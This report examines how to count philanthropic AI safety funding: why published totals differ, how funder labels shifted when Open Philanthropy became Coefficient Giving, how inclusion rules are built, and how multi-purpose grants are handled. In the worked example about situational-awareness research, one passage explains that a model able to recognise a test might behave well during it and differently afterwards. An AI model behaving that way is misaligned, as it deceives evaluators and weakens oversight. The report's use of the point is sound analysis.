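# Deciding which grants count as AI safety funding

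## What is counted, and why published totals disagree

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, especially from future systems far more capable than today's. It includes technical research, such as getting AI systems to do what their users intend, as well as policy work, training new researchers and founding new organizations. Foundations, pooled funds and wealthy individuals pay for much of the work done outside AI companies. Since 2017, several people have tried to add up this funding to learn how fast the field is growing and who pays for it. Their totals disagree, sometimes by more than a factor of two for the same funder in the same year.

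Published totals disagree most clearly about Open Philanthropy's giving in 2024. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety and mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The January 2025 update of McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023), which relies on funders' public grant databases, put its AI safety giving for 2024 at $63.6 million. The funder's own *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) gave a figure of $168 million for "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" in the same year, more than two and a half times as much.

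Neither figure need be wrong. Seeing how both can stand takes a look at the records that a counter works from.

### Grant records, labels and coding

A grant record is the entry a funder publishes for a single grant. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* is a typical one. Good Ventures is Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Coefficient Giving investigates each grant and formally recommends it to an outside funding partner, usually Good Ventures. The record lists the organization (FAR AI), the award date (April 2024), the amount ($2,160,000) and the purpose (general support, meaning money for the whole organization rather than one project). A short description adds that the grant covers three years, that FAR.AI incubates research meant to make AI systems more trustworthy, and that the grant falls within the focus area "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building".

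The focus area, or funder label, is the program under which a funder files its own grant. Open Philanthropy used a separate AI label, "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", for grants such as the $1.6 million in its *SeedAI — General Support* (2025). A search under that label alone would miss FAR.AI's $2.16 million, even though McAleese lists a 2023 grant to FAR.AI among examples of AI safety grants. Other funders publish less. When EA Funds, a group of donor-supported funds, opened its records, *EA Funds has a public grants database* described entries as containing the name of the fund, a project summary, the grantee and the payout, so anyone counting AI safety grants there has to work from the summary.

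A global catastrophic risk (GCR) is a risk that could harm people worldwide, such as an engineered pandemic. Existential risks are the extreme case, because they threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future. Both are a major concern of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good. Many AI safety funders have ties to the movement.

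Labels do not settle which grants count as AI safety funding, so whoever compiles a total must decide. Coding means using a written rule to assign each grant to a category or to decide whether it counts. The inclusion rule is the test a grant must pass to be counted, and the codebook is the document that contains this rule, the categories, rulings on hard cases, and examples. A narrow rule includes only work aimed at catastrophic or existential risks from advanced AI, while a broad rule also includes work on present harms of AI, such as discrimination, privacy loss and unsafe products. FAR.AI probably qualifies under either rule. Open Philanthropy's *Global Challenges Project — General Support (November 2024)* (2024) is harder to code because it records $496,000 for student workshops on AI safety and biosecurity without dividing the money between the two subjects.

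This report covers only philanthropic grants, meaning money that foundations, funds and individual donors give away. It excludes AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, government research programs and venture investments, even where they pay for the same kind of research. Most published counts are less strict about these exclusions.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running digest from a platform where donors fund such projects in public, profiles the main funders as of November 2026 (and gives 2025 totals, many of them estimates, for most of them):

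- Coefficient Giving funds about a dozen causes, AI safety among them, and finds most of its grants through its own research.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs grant rounds with the money of the investor Jaan Tallinn. Moskovitz joined as a second funder in 2026.
- Longview Philanthropy advises major donors and moves most of its money through recommendations to them.
- The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), part of EA Funds, made small grants to individuals and new projects from 2017 until it closed in August 2026.
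- The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, funds what it calls AI resilience, but by November 2026 it had not published a list of those grants.
- Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, works on AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them.
- The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors, mostly for work in Asia and Europe.
- The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pools donors' money to fill urgent gaps quickly.
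- Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, supports academic research.
- The Future of Life Institute (FLI) paid for many of the field's first small research projects and still makes a handful of grants a year.

McAleese estimates that about half of the LTFF's funding came from Open Philanthropy, so a total that includes both funders' grants in full counts some dollars twice.

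### The $104 million gap in 2024

Different categories probably explain much of the difference. In March 2025, the funder's chief executive wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) that the funder had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research projects in 2024. If "technical AI safety" means the same thing in the 2026 statement, the other $118 million, or 70% of the $168 million, went to security and field-building. Field-building brings people, skills and institutions into a field instead of doing its research. Security here includes keeping AI models from being stolen, an area that Berger said had lacked a clear internal owner in recent years, so field-building was probably most of the $118 million. Open Philanthropy put much of that work under its capacity-building label, including research mentorship, career coaching, online courses and the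 student workshops mentioned above. A tally of only the grants under the AI label would have missed it.

Coefficient Giving does not say whether its $168 million includes governance grants. Open Philanthropy's grants database lists one example from 2024, $2.5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), under the AI label. McAleese names GovAI among AI safety organizations, so McAleese's smaller tally presumably includes grants of this kind. If the $168 million omits them, the like-for-like gap would be wider than $104 million.

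The tally may also have fallen short within the AI label. Subtracting Berger's $50 million for technical research from the $63.6 million leaves $13.6 million for everything else under that label, including a year of grants for national policy, industry self-governance, international coordination and forecasting. That is possible, but it looks low. More likely, some of the year's technical grants were not online when McAleese counted.

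Late posting is a plausible reason for published totals to disagree. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* states that the funder typically publishes an entry within a few months of making a grant. An earlier version of the policy, Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages*, mentions delays from a backlog and from grantees who want to make their own announcement first. Coefficient Giving's guidance for grantees, *Public Frequently Asked Questions Institutions*, states that the funder waits until it has paid a grant before confirming that the grant is public. A count made in January 2025 would therefore have caught few of the grants from the last months of 2024. Entries also change after they appear. For example, the FAR.AI record notes that the amount was updated in July 2025.

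Manifund reported in November 2026 that a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organization, was still missing from the public database, though Coefficient Giving had announced it in July. Manifund also argues that the database understates 2025 funding, because the $351 million that the funder reports for technical safety, security and field-building is more than the $324.3 million listed for its whole Navigating Transformative AI Fund. This second argument is weaker because the funder lists another $85.0 million for 2025 under its GCR Opportunities Fund. If some of the field-building grants are there, the two funds' combined $409.3 million could account for the $351 million without any grants missing from the database.

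Some grants are never published. Under the earlier policy, Open Philanthropy publishes "almost all" of its grants and withholds a few for reasons of safety, privacy or impact, for example where a grantee works on contentious political issues and publicity would help its opponents. Some AI policy grants could well fit that description, though nobody outside can check how many. Other donors' money may be a larger omission. Berger said funders other than Good Ventures accounted for about 15% of what the organization raised or directed in 2024, and the database generally leaves their grants out. If the same 15% held for AI, and if the $168 million includes such money, the omitted grants would come to $25 million, about a quarter of the gap. Both conditions are doubtful. AI's proportion may have been lower, because a prominent part of the outside money was a new fund against lead poisoning, which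 raised $104 million to spend over four years.

An outsider can isolate some of these causes better than others. To measure late posting, an outsider can take the list of grants behind the January 2025 tally, apply the same rule to today's records with 2024 award dates, and count the increase as late entries plus later corrections. The effect of categories is partly measurable, since an outsider can add the AI-related grants under the capacity-building label and see how much the total rises. But the funder has not published the list of grants behind its $168 million, so someone could assemble a set that sums to about that amount without knowing whether it is the right set. The remaining difference combines withheld grants, other donors' money and any errors in the categories, which an outsider cannot separate using public records.

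The choice of figure affects the largest funder's share, which is its counted grants divided by all counted grants in the same period. McAleese's table for 2024 totals $111.2 million, of which Open Philanthropy's $63.6 million is 57%. Replacing that $63.6 million with $168 million and leaving the other rows alone raises the share to 78%. That is not a fair correction either, because the other rows have the same weakness. McAleese lists $19.86 million in SFF grants for 2024, including $13.2 million for AI safety, while SFF's own chart, as Manifund reports it, shows $41 million for the year. Counting all $41 million as AI safety, which is generous, lowers the share to 69%.

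### Five published counts and their rules

Estimates for the whole field disagree for similar reasons, and the differences in their rules go further than the choice of topics.

| Count | Period | Figure | What was in | What was out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) | 2016 | $6.56 million | Budgets of organizations explicitly working to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, including company teams | Mainstream computer science on verification and control; near-term AI policy |
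| 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) | 2019 | About $40 million | Effective altruism money for AI risk | Money from outside effective altruism |
| Toby Ord, *The Precipice* (2020), as quoted by McAleese | 2020 | $10–50 million | Spending on reducing AI risk | Not itemized in the quotation |
| McAleese, January 2025 update | 2024 | $111.2 million | Grants by major funders for reducing risks from advanced AI; some government and company grant programs | Fairness, privacy, ethics, disinformation, effects on jobs; companies' own teams |
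| Trace, from Manifund's *Announcing Trace* | 2003 to August 2026 | $2.8 billion | Grants from many public sources, plus marked estimates for giving that funders do not report | No full coverage of other causes, such as animal welfare |

Farquhar counted organizations' budgets rather than grants. The count included organizations that described themselves, or that people in the field described, as focused on AI safety. For those with only a partial focus, Farquhar estimated the relevant portion from their projects, an early use of what this report calls a partial weight. The 2016 total of $6.56 million includes $1.60 million for company teams, based on a rough guess of $300,000 per researcher, so $4.96 million is a better starting point for estimating philanthropic funding.

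Farquhar also assigned money to the year in which grantees did the work. For a round of FLI grants awarded in 2015, Farquhar assumed that grantees spent nothing that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. McAleese counts all of a multi-year grant in the year the funder makes it, and says this explains some of the jumps in Open Philanthropy's annual totals. For example, an $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley, covers five years but is counted entirely in 2021. McAleese's method adds $2.16 million to 2024 for the FAR.AI grant, while spreading the grant evenly over its three years would add $0.72 million. The two methods give similar totals over a long period, but McAleese's gives higher annual figures when funding is growing fast.

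Farquhar's totals depend heavily on how much spending they include from one borderline organization, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). CFAR teaches reasoning skills, and some of its participants work on AI safety. Farquhar counted none of the $920,000 it spent in 2015. Including all of it would have raised that year's total of $3.28 million by 28%. The 2016 entry for rationality training is only $40,000. For 2017, Farquhar warned that CFAR alone might account for more than 10% of all AI safety spending.

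CFAR also accounts for most of the difference between the two published versions of Farquhar's 2017 forecast. The article's breakdown by field totals $9.09 million, which McAleese rounds to $9 million, with the rationality entry still to be determined. The heading above the article's 2017 chart gives $10.5 million. Farquhar explains that the charts, unlike the breakdown, assume $1 million of spending by CFAR. Adding that to the breakdown gives $10.09 million, which leaves about $0.4 million unexplained. Both figures come from an early 2017 forecast that Farquhar called a very loose guess, so neither should appear in a series as recorded spending.

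The estimates for 2019 and 2020 are much coarser. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, made its allocation figures in early 2020 and described them as extremely rough. Benjamin Todd (2021), who wrote the post, put potential risks from AI at about 10% of effective altruism funding, with biosecurity at another 10% and near-term US policy at 8%. The $40 million figure is McAleese's report of the same work. Ord's range for 2020 spans a factor of five and includes the 2019 figure, so funding could have risen a lot, stayed the same or fallen a lot between the two years. Counting only grants from the effective altruism movement is convenient because a few databases hold most of them, but it sorts grants by donor. A grant to a laboratory would count if an effective altruist foundation made it, but not if a technology company made the same grant.

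McAleese's narrow rule covers risks from advanced AI and explicitly excludes work on fairness, privacy, ethics, disinformation and the labor market, because McAleese considers it less neglected and less important in the long term. The wording refers to AI safety research, but the examples go beyond research and include an SFF grant to the Campaign for Responsible AI. Someone who applied the wording literally would get a smaller total than McAleese did.

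The 2024 total also includes $10 million from the US National Science Foundation, $9.9 million from an OpenAI grant program, and $3 million from a fund set up by an association of AI companies, none of which is philanthropic in the sense used here. Without this money, the total falls to $88.3 million and Open Philanthropy's share rises from 57% to 72%. Some of the National Science Foundation money may also be counted twice, because Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million of that program's $20 million budget. McAleese did avoid double counting elsewhere, by subtracting Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF from Open Philanthropy's total. The total excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which McAleese estimates separately at $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

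McAleese's method was hardest to apply to very large gifts. In 2021 FLI received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million, about six times McAleese's total for 2024. McAleese left it off the chart but included another cryptocurrency donation to FLI, of $25 million. Money given to a grantmaker has not yet reached anyone's research, which is a sensible reason to leave out the larger gift, but it applies to the smaller one too. Grants from the FTX Future Fund were also hard to count, because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. McAleese credits the fund with about $32 million in AI safety grants up to August 2022, but warns that this may be too high if many were never paid.

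Trace, which Manifund launched in August 2026, covers over 4,500 grants from more than 700 funders. Its $2.8 billion total has accumulated since 2003, so it cannot be compared with the annual figures. McAleese starts from a definition, whereas Manifund starts by gathering data from grant databases, tax filings and recipients' own disclosures, and uses an AI model to assign most of the cause tags. It fills in best guesses for funders that do not report. Trace lists $47 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, but individual grants make up only 9% of that. The rest has no listed recipient or purpose to classify, so a count must include or exclude all of it. Trace's sources also include the UK government's AI Security Institute, and a philanthropic total would have to exclude its grants.

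Even official databases are incomplete, and Trace has the same gaps. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* puts the LTFF's lifetime giving at just under $35 million across more than 820 grants, while the public database that Manifund checked lists 700 grants worth $30.6 million. By November 1, 2026, Trace had grown by $700 million to $3.5 billion and more than 4,900 grants. Some of the increase is presumably new giving, and some may be older grants that Manifund has since found, so a figure from Trace means little without its access date.

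## Writing the rule for what counts

An inclusion rule only works if grant records contain the facts it depends on. Records vary a lot, but most share a few basic fields. The data standard of 360Giving, a British charity that helps funders publish their grants, requires a title, a description, an amount awarded and an award date, among other fields. Candid's *Share your grants data*, the reporting guide of a US nonprofit that collects grant records, also requires a description but only recommends adding the program area and subject. Someone counting grants can therefore apply a rule based on descriptions to most funders, but can apply one based on program labels only to the funders that publish them.

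### Five possible tests

A rule can classify grants by the funder's label, the grantee's identity, the grant's stated purpose, the risk the work is meant to reduce, or the research method.

The label is the easiest test to apply, since it needs one field and no judgment, but it makes errors in both directions. Open Philanthropy used its AI label for a $500,000 leadership training program at Speculative Technologies, a nonprofit research organization. The program may have had some connection to AI, but the grant's title doesn't suggest one, and a counter who relies on the label would include it without checking. The same counter would include $461,069 for Training for Good, partly for a fellowship in EU technology policy, but miss $2.34 million for AI fellowships at ERA, which Open Philanthropy filed under capacity building. The label can also differ between grants to the same program. MATS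 (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) gives aspiring AI safety researchers mentors and training. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* records $245,000 for it under the AI label, and *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records $3,382,029 a year later under capacity building. A search on the AI label would find 7% of the money in these two records.

A test of the grantee's identity needs a list of organizations that the counter has already judged to work on AI safety. Farquhar's 2017 count mostly used this method. The test suits general support, because a grant to a whole organization has no narrower purpose to check. It wrongly includes listed organizations' work on other subjects, and it misses safety work at institutions that mainly do something else. For example, Open Philanthropy funded research on AI safety and computational complexity theory at the University of Texas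 at Austin, and gave $37,000 to SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, to improve AI benchmarks. Listing the whole university would capture the first grant but also add a much larger amount of unrelated work. The recorded recipient may also be a partner in someone else's project or its administrator. The $245,000 for MATS went to Conjecture, an AI company that was collaborating on the program with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative.

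A test based on a grant's stated purpose, taken from its title and description, would find both the Texas and the SecureBio grants. It fails when they give little detail, as with a title like "General Support" and one sentence about the grantee. It also fails if the person counting searches for keywords instead of reading. Open Philanthropy's database includes $563,248 to the Children's National Research Institute for AI that diagnoses rheumatic heart disease. A search for "AI" would find that grant, but anyone who read the title could quickly exclude it because its purpose is to improve health care, not to make AI safer.

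Only the risk test can separate a narrow rule from a broad one, and it needs information that many records lack. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*, a copy of one of the funder's records from February 2025, lists a $775,000 grant to a laboratory that develops ways for AI agents to work with and around people. The description doesn't mention catastrophe, but the funder filed the grant under AI risk, so it presumably saw a connection. The researchers may see their work differently. Berger and Oehlsen write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the funder's early grantees often disagreed about what the risks from AI were.

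A risk test has to specify whose intention matters. If it uses the funder's, ordinary robotics research counts when a foundation worried about AI risk pays for it, but not when another foundation pays for the same work. Using the grantee's intention treats all funders alike, but it requires more reading and will miss academics who avoid talking about catastrophe. The grantee's account seems the better default, with the funder's reasons used only where the funder has published them for that particular grant, since a general label is too weak as evidence of intention.

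The last option is to classify grants by research method, for example by including all work on interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) or robustness (keeping a system reliable when its inputs are unusual or hostile). This requires a technical description of the work and someone able to judge it. It misses most policy work and training programs, which have no such method, and it includes a lot of ordinary engineering. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) ran into this problem with academic papers in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched two indexes for AI terms combined with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", which produced 2,666 papers, and found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They then discarded papers that were not mainly about AI, were not clearly motivated by a need for safe AI, or applied only to one specialized use. This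 left 383 of the 2,783 papers, or 14%. The same search would produce far fewer false matches in an AI safety funder's database, but someone searching a general science foundation's records should expect to discard most of the results.

The most workable rule is to classify a grant by its stated purpose and the risk it is meant to address, or by the grantee's main work if the grant is for general support. Labels and methods are still useful for finding candidate grants.

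### A narrow definition and a broad one

The two rules below follow that approach. In both, the purpose of a general support grant is the main work of the organization that receives it.

- Narrow rule: count a grant if its main purpose is to reduce the chance that advanced AI causes a global catastrophe, through extreme misuse, loss of human control, or changes too fast for institutions to handle. Research, policy work and field-building all qualify.
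- Broad rule: count a grant if its main purpose is to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, present or future. Everything under the narrow rule qualifies, and so does work on discrimination, privacy loss, unsafe products and similar harms. A grant that uses AI for some other good purpose does not.

The three routes to catastrophe in the narrow rule come from Berger and Oehlsen. They argue that philanthropy should concentrate on the highest-stakes risks, partly because companies have little commercial reason to invest in preventing them. If that is right, people deciding where to give need to know how much money goes to those risks, and a total that includes grants for consumer privacy would make work on them look better funded than it is. *Managing AI Risks* (2023) adds that societies took decades to confront climate change and may not have that long for AI, so they should prepare for the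 largest risks well before they appear.

Both are arguments about priorities, and neither shows that work on smaller harms falls outside AI safety. *Managing AI Risks* lists amplified social injustice among the dangers and calls for action on ongoing harms too. Berger and Oehlsen are describing the program of their own organization, which is openly skeptical of regulation aimed at smaller-scale harms. A rule modeled on the largest funder's priorities will tend to include most of that funder's AI grants and fewer of everyone else's.

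The case for the broad rule is that the narrow one misdescribes the field. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that equating AI safety with existential risk shuts out researchers who work on safety for other reasons, gives the public a false picture, and leads people who doubt the catastrophic predictions to resist safety measures. In the 383 papers, they found eight types of risk, including adversarial attacks, unsafe exploration by learning systems and poor monitoring. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy or unusual data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see this work as continuing safety engineering in fields such as aviation and medicine.

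That finding is weaker than it looks because the search terms partly determined it. A search for "robust" will find many papers about robustness to noise. The review also left out discussion on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the debate about catastrophic risk takes place, and its database search ended in November 2023. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge both limits. The eight types are mostly about technical reliability, so the review supports counting work on unsafe products more directly than work on discrimination or privacy. A long dispute between safety and ethics researchers also bears on whether to count the latter.

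The better argument for the broad rule is that near-term and long-term problems share methods. Research on adversarial robustness, for example, can protect a current product from hackers and might also help keep a much more capable system under control. Under the narrow rule, therefore, only part of a project might count, and two careful people could classify the same interpretability grant differently, a problem the broad rule avoids.

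Someone counting grants can apply both the narrow and the broad rule in one reading and publish two totals, since every grant that passes the narrow rule also passes the broad one. The broad total needs a wider search, because many funders of work on discrimination or privacy would never call themselves AI safety funders, and their grants will not be in the databases that AI safety counts usually draw on. Applying the broad rule only to the usual funders will make the total too low and the largest funder's share too high.

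### How Coefficient Giving's labels changed

When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, its program labels changed too. On November 18, 2025, Coefficient Giving (2025) announced that its former program areas had become funds that other donors could support. "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" became the Navigating Transformative AI Fund. The capacity-building program had already been renamed once, from "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, a staff post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that the program's work is now split between the AI fund and a new Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund, while the team and what it works on remain the same.

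So the same people kept making the same kinds of grants under different labels. Capacity-building staff are now among the leads of the AI fund, which also includes the call for proposals in Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*. The old categories overlapped too. In May 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* already invited proposals to increase the number of people working on AI risk.

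Comparisons between years depend heavily on whether the funder also moved its old grants, and its running totals suggest that it did. Open Philanthropy put the program's lifetime total at more than 1,080 grants in May 2024, and its *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* gave a total of more than 1,310 in July 2025. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, the page for the new fund led by a capacity-building director, now gives a lifetime total of just over 250. A lifetime total can only fall by a thousand if the funder has moved grants elsewhere or changed how it counts them.

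Coefficient Giving very likely moved at least some old capacity-building grants into the AI fund, based on the drop in the running total and one grant record. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS 4.0* copies an entry for $1,240,840 awarded in June 2023 for an earlier round of MATS. The entry is tagged "Navigating Transformative AI", a name that did not exist in 2023. But its description, which Longterm Wiki also reproduces, places the funding in the focus area of growing the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks. The funder probably changed the tag and left the description alone.

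The amount of money that moved is much less clear. The stated lifetime total was more than $500 million for the old program and is more than $400 million for the new fund, but both figures are rounded down and the new one includes later grants. The average grant rose from roughly $0.4 million to $1.6 million, so many of the grants that moved were probably small awards to individuals. A precise answer would require comparing a saved copy of the old database with the current one.

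Someone searching by label for AI grants from 2023 would probably have missed the $1.24 million in the MATS record before the renaming, but would find it now. A chart that joined an old count to a new one could therefore show growth that came entirely from relabeling.

Records of 2025 grants were still changing in autumn 2026. Manifund found that the GCR Opportunities Fund's figure for 2025 fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million in the two weeks to October 1, 2026. Manifund's explanation is that the funder re-dates or reclassifies existing grants as well as adding new ones. Reclassifying $12 million into the AI fund would leave the combined total for 2025 unchanged, while re-dating it to another year would reduce that total.

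Some of the Opportunities Fund's grants probably pass the narrow rule and others do not, so it would be wrong to include or exclude the whole fund. Manifund's summary table includes all of it, putting Coefficient Giving's AI safety donations for 2025 at $409 million, the sum of both funds. But Coefficient Giving describes the Opportunities Fund as work outside its dedicated AI and biosecurity funds, including support for the effective altruism movement. Excluding the fund based on that description would remove $85.0 million, or 21% of Manifund's figure.

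Other labels are no more stable. In August 2026, EA Funds replaced the Long-Term Future Fund with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a different scope. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the new fund limits biosecurity and nuclear grants to projects that overlap with AI, and allows a small minority of grants on subjects such as digital sentience. Good Ventures' website adds another set of labels for Coefficient Giving's grants. Its page *Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"* lists $25.6 million for BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organization, under a tag too general to identify it as an AI grant. The remedy is to save a dated copy of each database, keep the original label next to the current one, and avoid using either label to decide whether a grant counts.

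### Settling the unit, date and amount first

Two people can agree on which grants count as AI safety funding and still publish different totals because one adds up awards and the other adds up payments. If nobody settles such choices before classifying grants, the gap can look like a disagreement about what AI safety is.

The gap between awards and payments can be very large for a new funder. Manifund, citing Inside Philanthropy, reports that by late September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programs, approved over $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million. Someone counting grants could defend using any of the three figures. Candid asks funders to mark each amount as either paid or authorized, but most of the AI safety databases list only awards, so awards are the practical default. However, awards can shrink after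 they are announced. SFF first put the recommendations in its 2026 main round at $64.58 million and had cut that to $63.13 million by mid-October.

Multi-year grants also need a decision, as the FAR.AI grant did. BlueDot's three-year grant adds $25.6 million to 2025 if counted by award date, or about $8.5 million a year if spread over its term. An even larger award, such as the multi-year grant behind the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group in Washington, can distort a year's total. Spreading better reflects what organizations have available to spend, but it requires a duration for every grant, and many records have none. If the main total uses the award year and durations are noted where they exist, others can recalculate the totals with grants spread out.

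Totals for recent years need a warning, whichever date the counter uses. According to Candid's *Grants data fact sheet*, data from US tax filings can take six months to two years to arrive after the filing date, so a total that relies on them will almost always understate the latest year.

A grant's amount can also change. One of Open Philanthropy's grants to ARENA, a program that trains engineers for alignment work, was for £845,790. The funder converted this to $1,037,061 at the time and later updated the dollar figure. Longterm Wiki's *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers — Scholarship Support* shows that the funder adjusted a total because recipients had returned $700. Using the funder's latest dollar figure, with the date of access, is simpler than redoing the conversions.

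The rule also needs to define a single grant, because one record can contain several. The MATS entry for June 2023, for example, combines three. This has little effect on the dollar total, but it makes the number of grants a poor measure. Regranting, where an organization passes on money from another funder, matters more. According to Manifund, BlueDot had made $9.15 million in grants of its own by November 2026. Some of that money may have come from Coefficient Giving, which creates the same risk of double counting as the LTFF's grants. 360Giving's standard has a field for grants intended for redistribution, which helps where funders use it. Counting the money once, under the original donor, is usually best, because crediting it to the regrantor would understate the largest funder's share.

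Equity investments are hard to classify because Open Philanthropy's database listed grants together with impact investments, which buy part of a company at least partly for the social benefit. Manifund reports that in October 2026 Coefficient Giving said that it and Good Ventures by default donate the equity from their AI and biosecurity investments to the Against Malaria Foundation. These investments may soon become much larger. According to the Against Malaria Foundation, Coefficient Giving expects to have invested hundreds of millions of dollars in this way by the end of 2027.

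Listing all equity separately from the main total avoids counting the same money twice. An investor might buy shares in an AI safety company and then give them to a global health charity. Because the investor seeks no profit, the purchase could arguably be treated as a grant to the company. But the charity also receives something of value, so a database could show both an AI safety investment and a global health grant.

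Donated computing has no cash amount. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA pledged computing worth $250 million over five years for AI safety and security research in Britain. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) put this at $50 million a year for academic laboratories, which is more than SFF's total giving in 2025. The research would probably pass at least the broad rule, since trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026) reported that it would include testing autonomous AI agents and finding ways to reduce their risks. But according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026), NVIDIA is providing computing capacity through British cloud companies, not grant payments.

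The $250 million is NVIDIA's own valuation of its pledge. If the company used market prices, its actual cost could be much lower. Laboratories might also have spent the same sum on salaries if they had been free to choose. Manifund left the pledge out of its summary table and mentioned it separately, which seems right. A philanthropic total would exclude the pledge anyway because NVIDIA is a company, but a foundation could make the same kind of gift, so the rule should cover such gifts. Cash grants that researchers spend on computing count as usual.

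### Six yes-or-no questions

Once the counter has settled these choices and sorted the records by award date, each record can go through the same sequence:

1. Is this a gift of money from a foundation, a fund or an individual donor? If not, leave it out of the total and list it separately if it seems relevant.
2. Does the total already include this money under another funder or record? If so, leave it out.
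3. Do the description and the grantee's own pages make the main purpose clear? If not, list the grant as unclassified.
4. Does the codebook have a special ruling for this kind of grant? If so, follow the ruling, which may assign a partial weight, and stop.
5. Is the main purpose to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including by field-building? If not, exclude the grant.
6. Is that harm a global catastrophe from advanced AI? If so, count the grant under both rules. If not, count it under the broad rule only.

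Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — Situational Awareness Research* is an easy case. Open Philanthropy recommended three grants for research led by Owain Evans on whether machine learning models have situational awareness, meaning roughly that a model knows what it is and can tell whether someone is testing it. The grants are philanthropic gifts of money, so the answer to question 1 is yes. They went to three organizations, so for question 2 the counter should check that none of them has a separate entry for the same money. If none does, the answer is no. The purpose is clear, and ordinary technical research like this needs no special ruling.

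The answer to question 5 is also yes, because the researchers are looking for a property that could make AI systems unsafe. The answer to question 6 is yes too, although the description doesn't mention a catastrophe. A model that recognizes a test could behave well during it and differently afterwards, which would make loss of control harder to prevent. Berger and Oehlsen include evaluations for this kind of deception in their work on worst-case risks. The grant therefore counts in full under both rules.

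The description gives a total of $408,971, but the funder updated the record in September 2025 and it now shows about $444,000. The later figure is the one to use, since the number in the description is about 8% too low.

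## Existential-risk centers and other grants with several purposes

General support for a center that studies several catastrophic risks is much harder to code than the grants for situational-awareness research, which had a single subject. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford worked on AI, biosecurity and macrostrategy, which is the study of how present choices could affect humanity's long-term prospects. Open Philanthropy's database lists eight grants to FHI under four different labels, for a total of $20.4 million. Counting only funding under the AI label gives $2.0 million, while counting everything except the grant labeled biosecurity gives $20.3 million.

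Most of the difference comes from one award. Open Philanthropy's July 2018 record *Future of Humanity Institute* lists $12,250,810 for work on AI risk, biosecurity and macrostrategy, under the label "Global Catastrophic Risks". The largest parts were for a training program, biosecurity researchers and the institute's AI governance program, but the record doesn't give an amount for each. Good Ventures lists the same award under both AI risk and biosecurity.

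Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) describes a grant of $1,995,425 in general support, which the funder filed under AI. FHI planned to put £1 million of the grant's £1.62 million into its reserves, so that money could not be assigned to a subject until it was spent. The same page also gives reasons for an earlier grant to hire a biosecurity researcher. Still, the AI label had some basis, because the funder described FHI as focusing on existential risks, especially those from advanced AI.

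Grants to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative raise the same problem with teaching. Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* lists $1.5 million, awarded in January 2021, for student education about global catastrophic risks. Two professors who teach "Preventing Human Extinction" planned to spend it on fellowships, research, career development and a speaker series. Open Philanthropy filed that grant under "Global Catastrophic Risks." It filed another $630,000, for general support, under its capacity-building label and described that grant as a way to grow the community of people working to reduce these risks. Neither grant has the AI label, although the initiative also collaborated on MATS.

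Other funders' grants can be even harder to divide. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023) records $1 million that enabled the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) to fund a director's post for five years. A director supports all of a center's work, and in 2022 CSER's work included papers on climate change and volcanic eruptions as well as advice to governments on pandemics, nuclear risks and AI. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is smaller but has a similarly wide scope. In *GCRI Receives $140,000 for General Support*, its executive director, Baum, reported $90,000 from Jaan Tallinn and $50,000 from Jed McCaleb, and gave no purpose narrower than GCRI's mission.

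An older Open Philanthropy page lists FHI, CSER and GCRI among organizations focused on global catastrophic risks broadly, but it also lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI. Anyone counting AI safety grants therefore has to check whether each organization on such a list is a general center.

### Four ways to count a mixed grant

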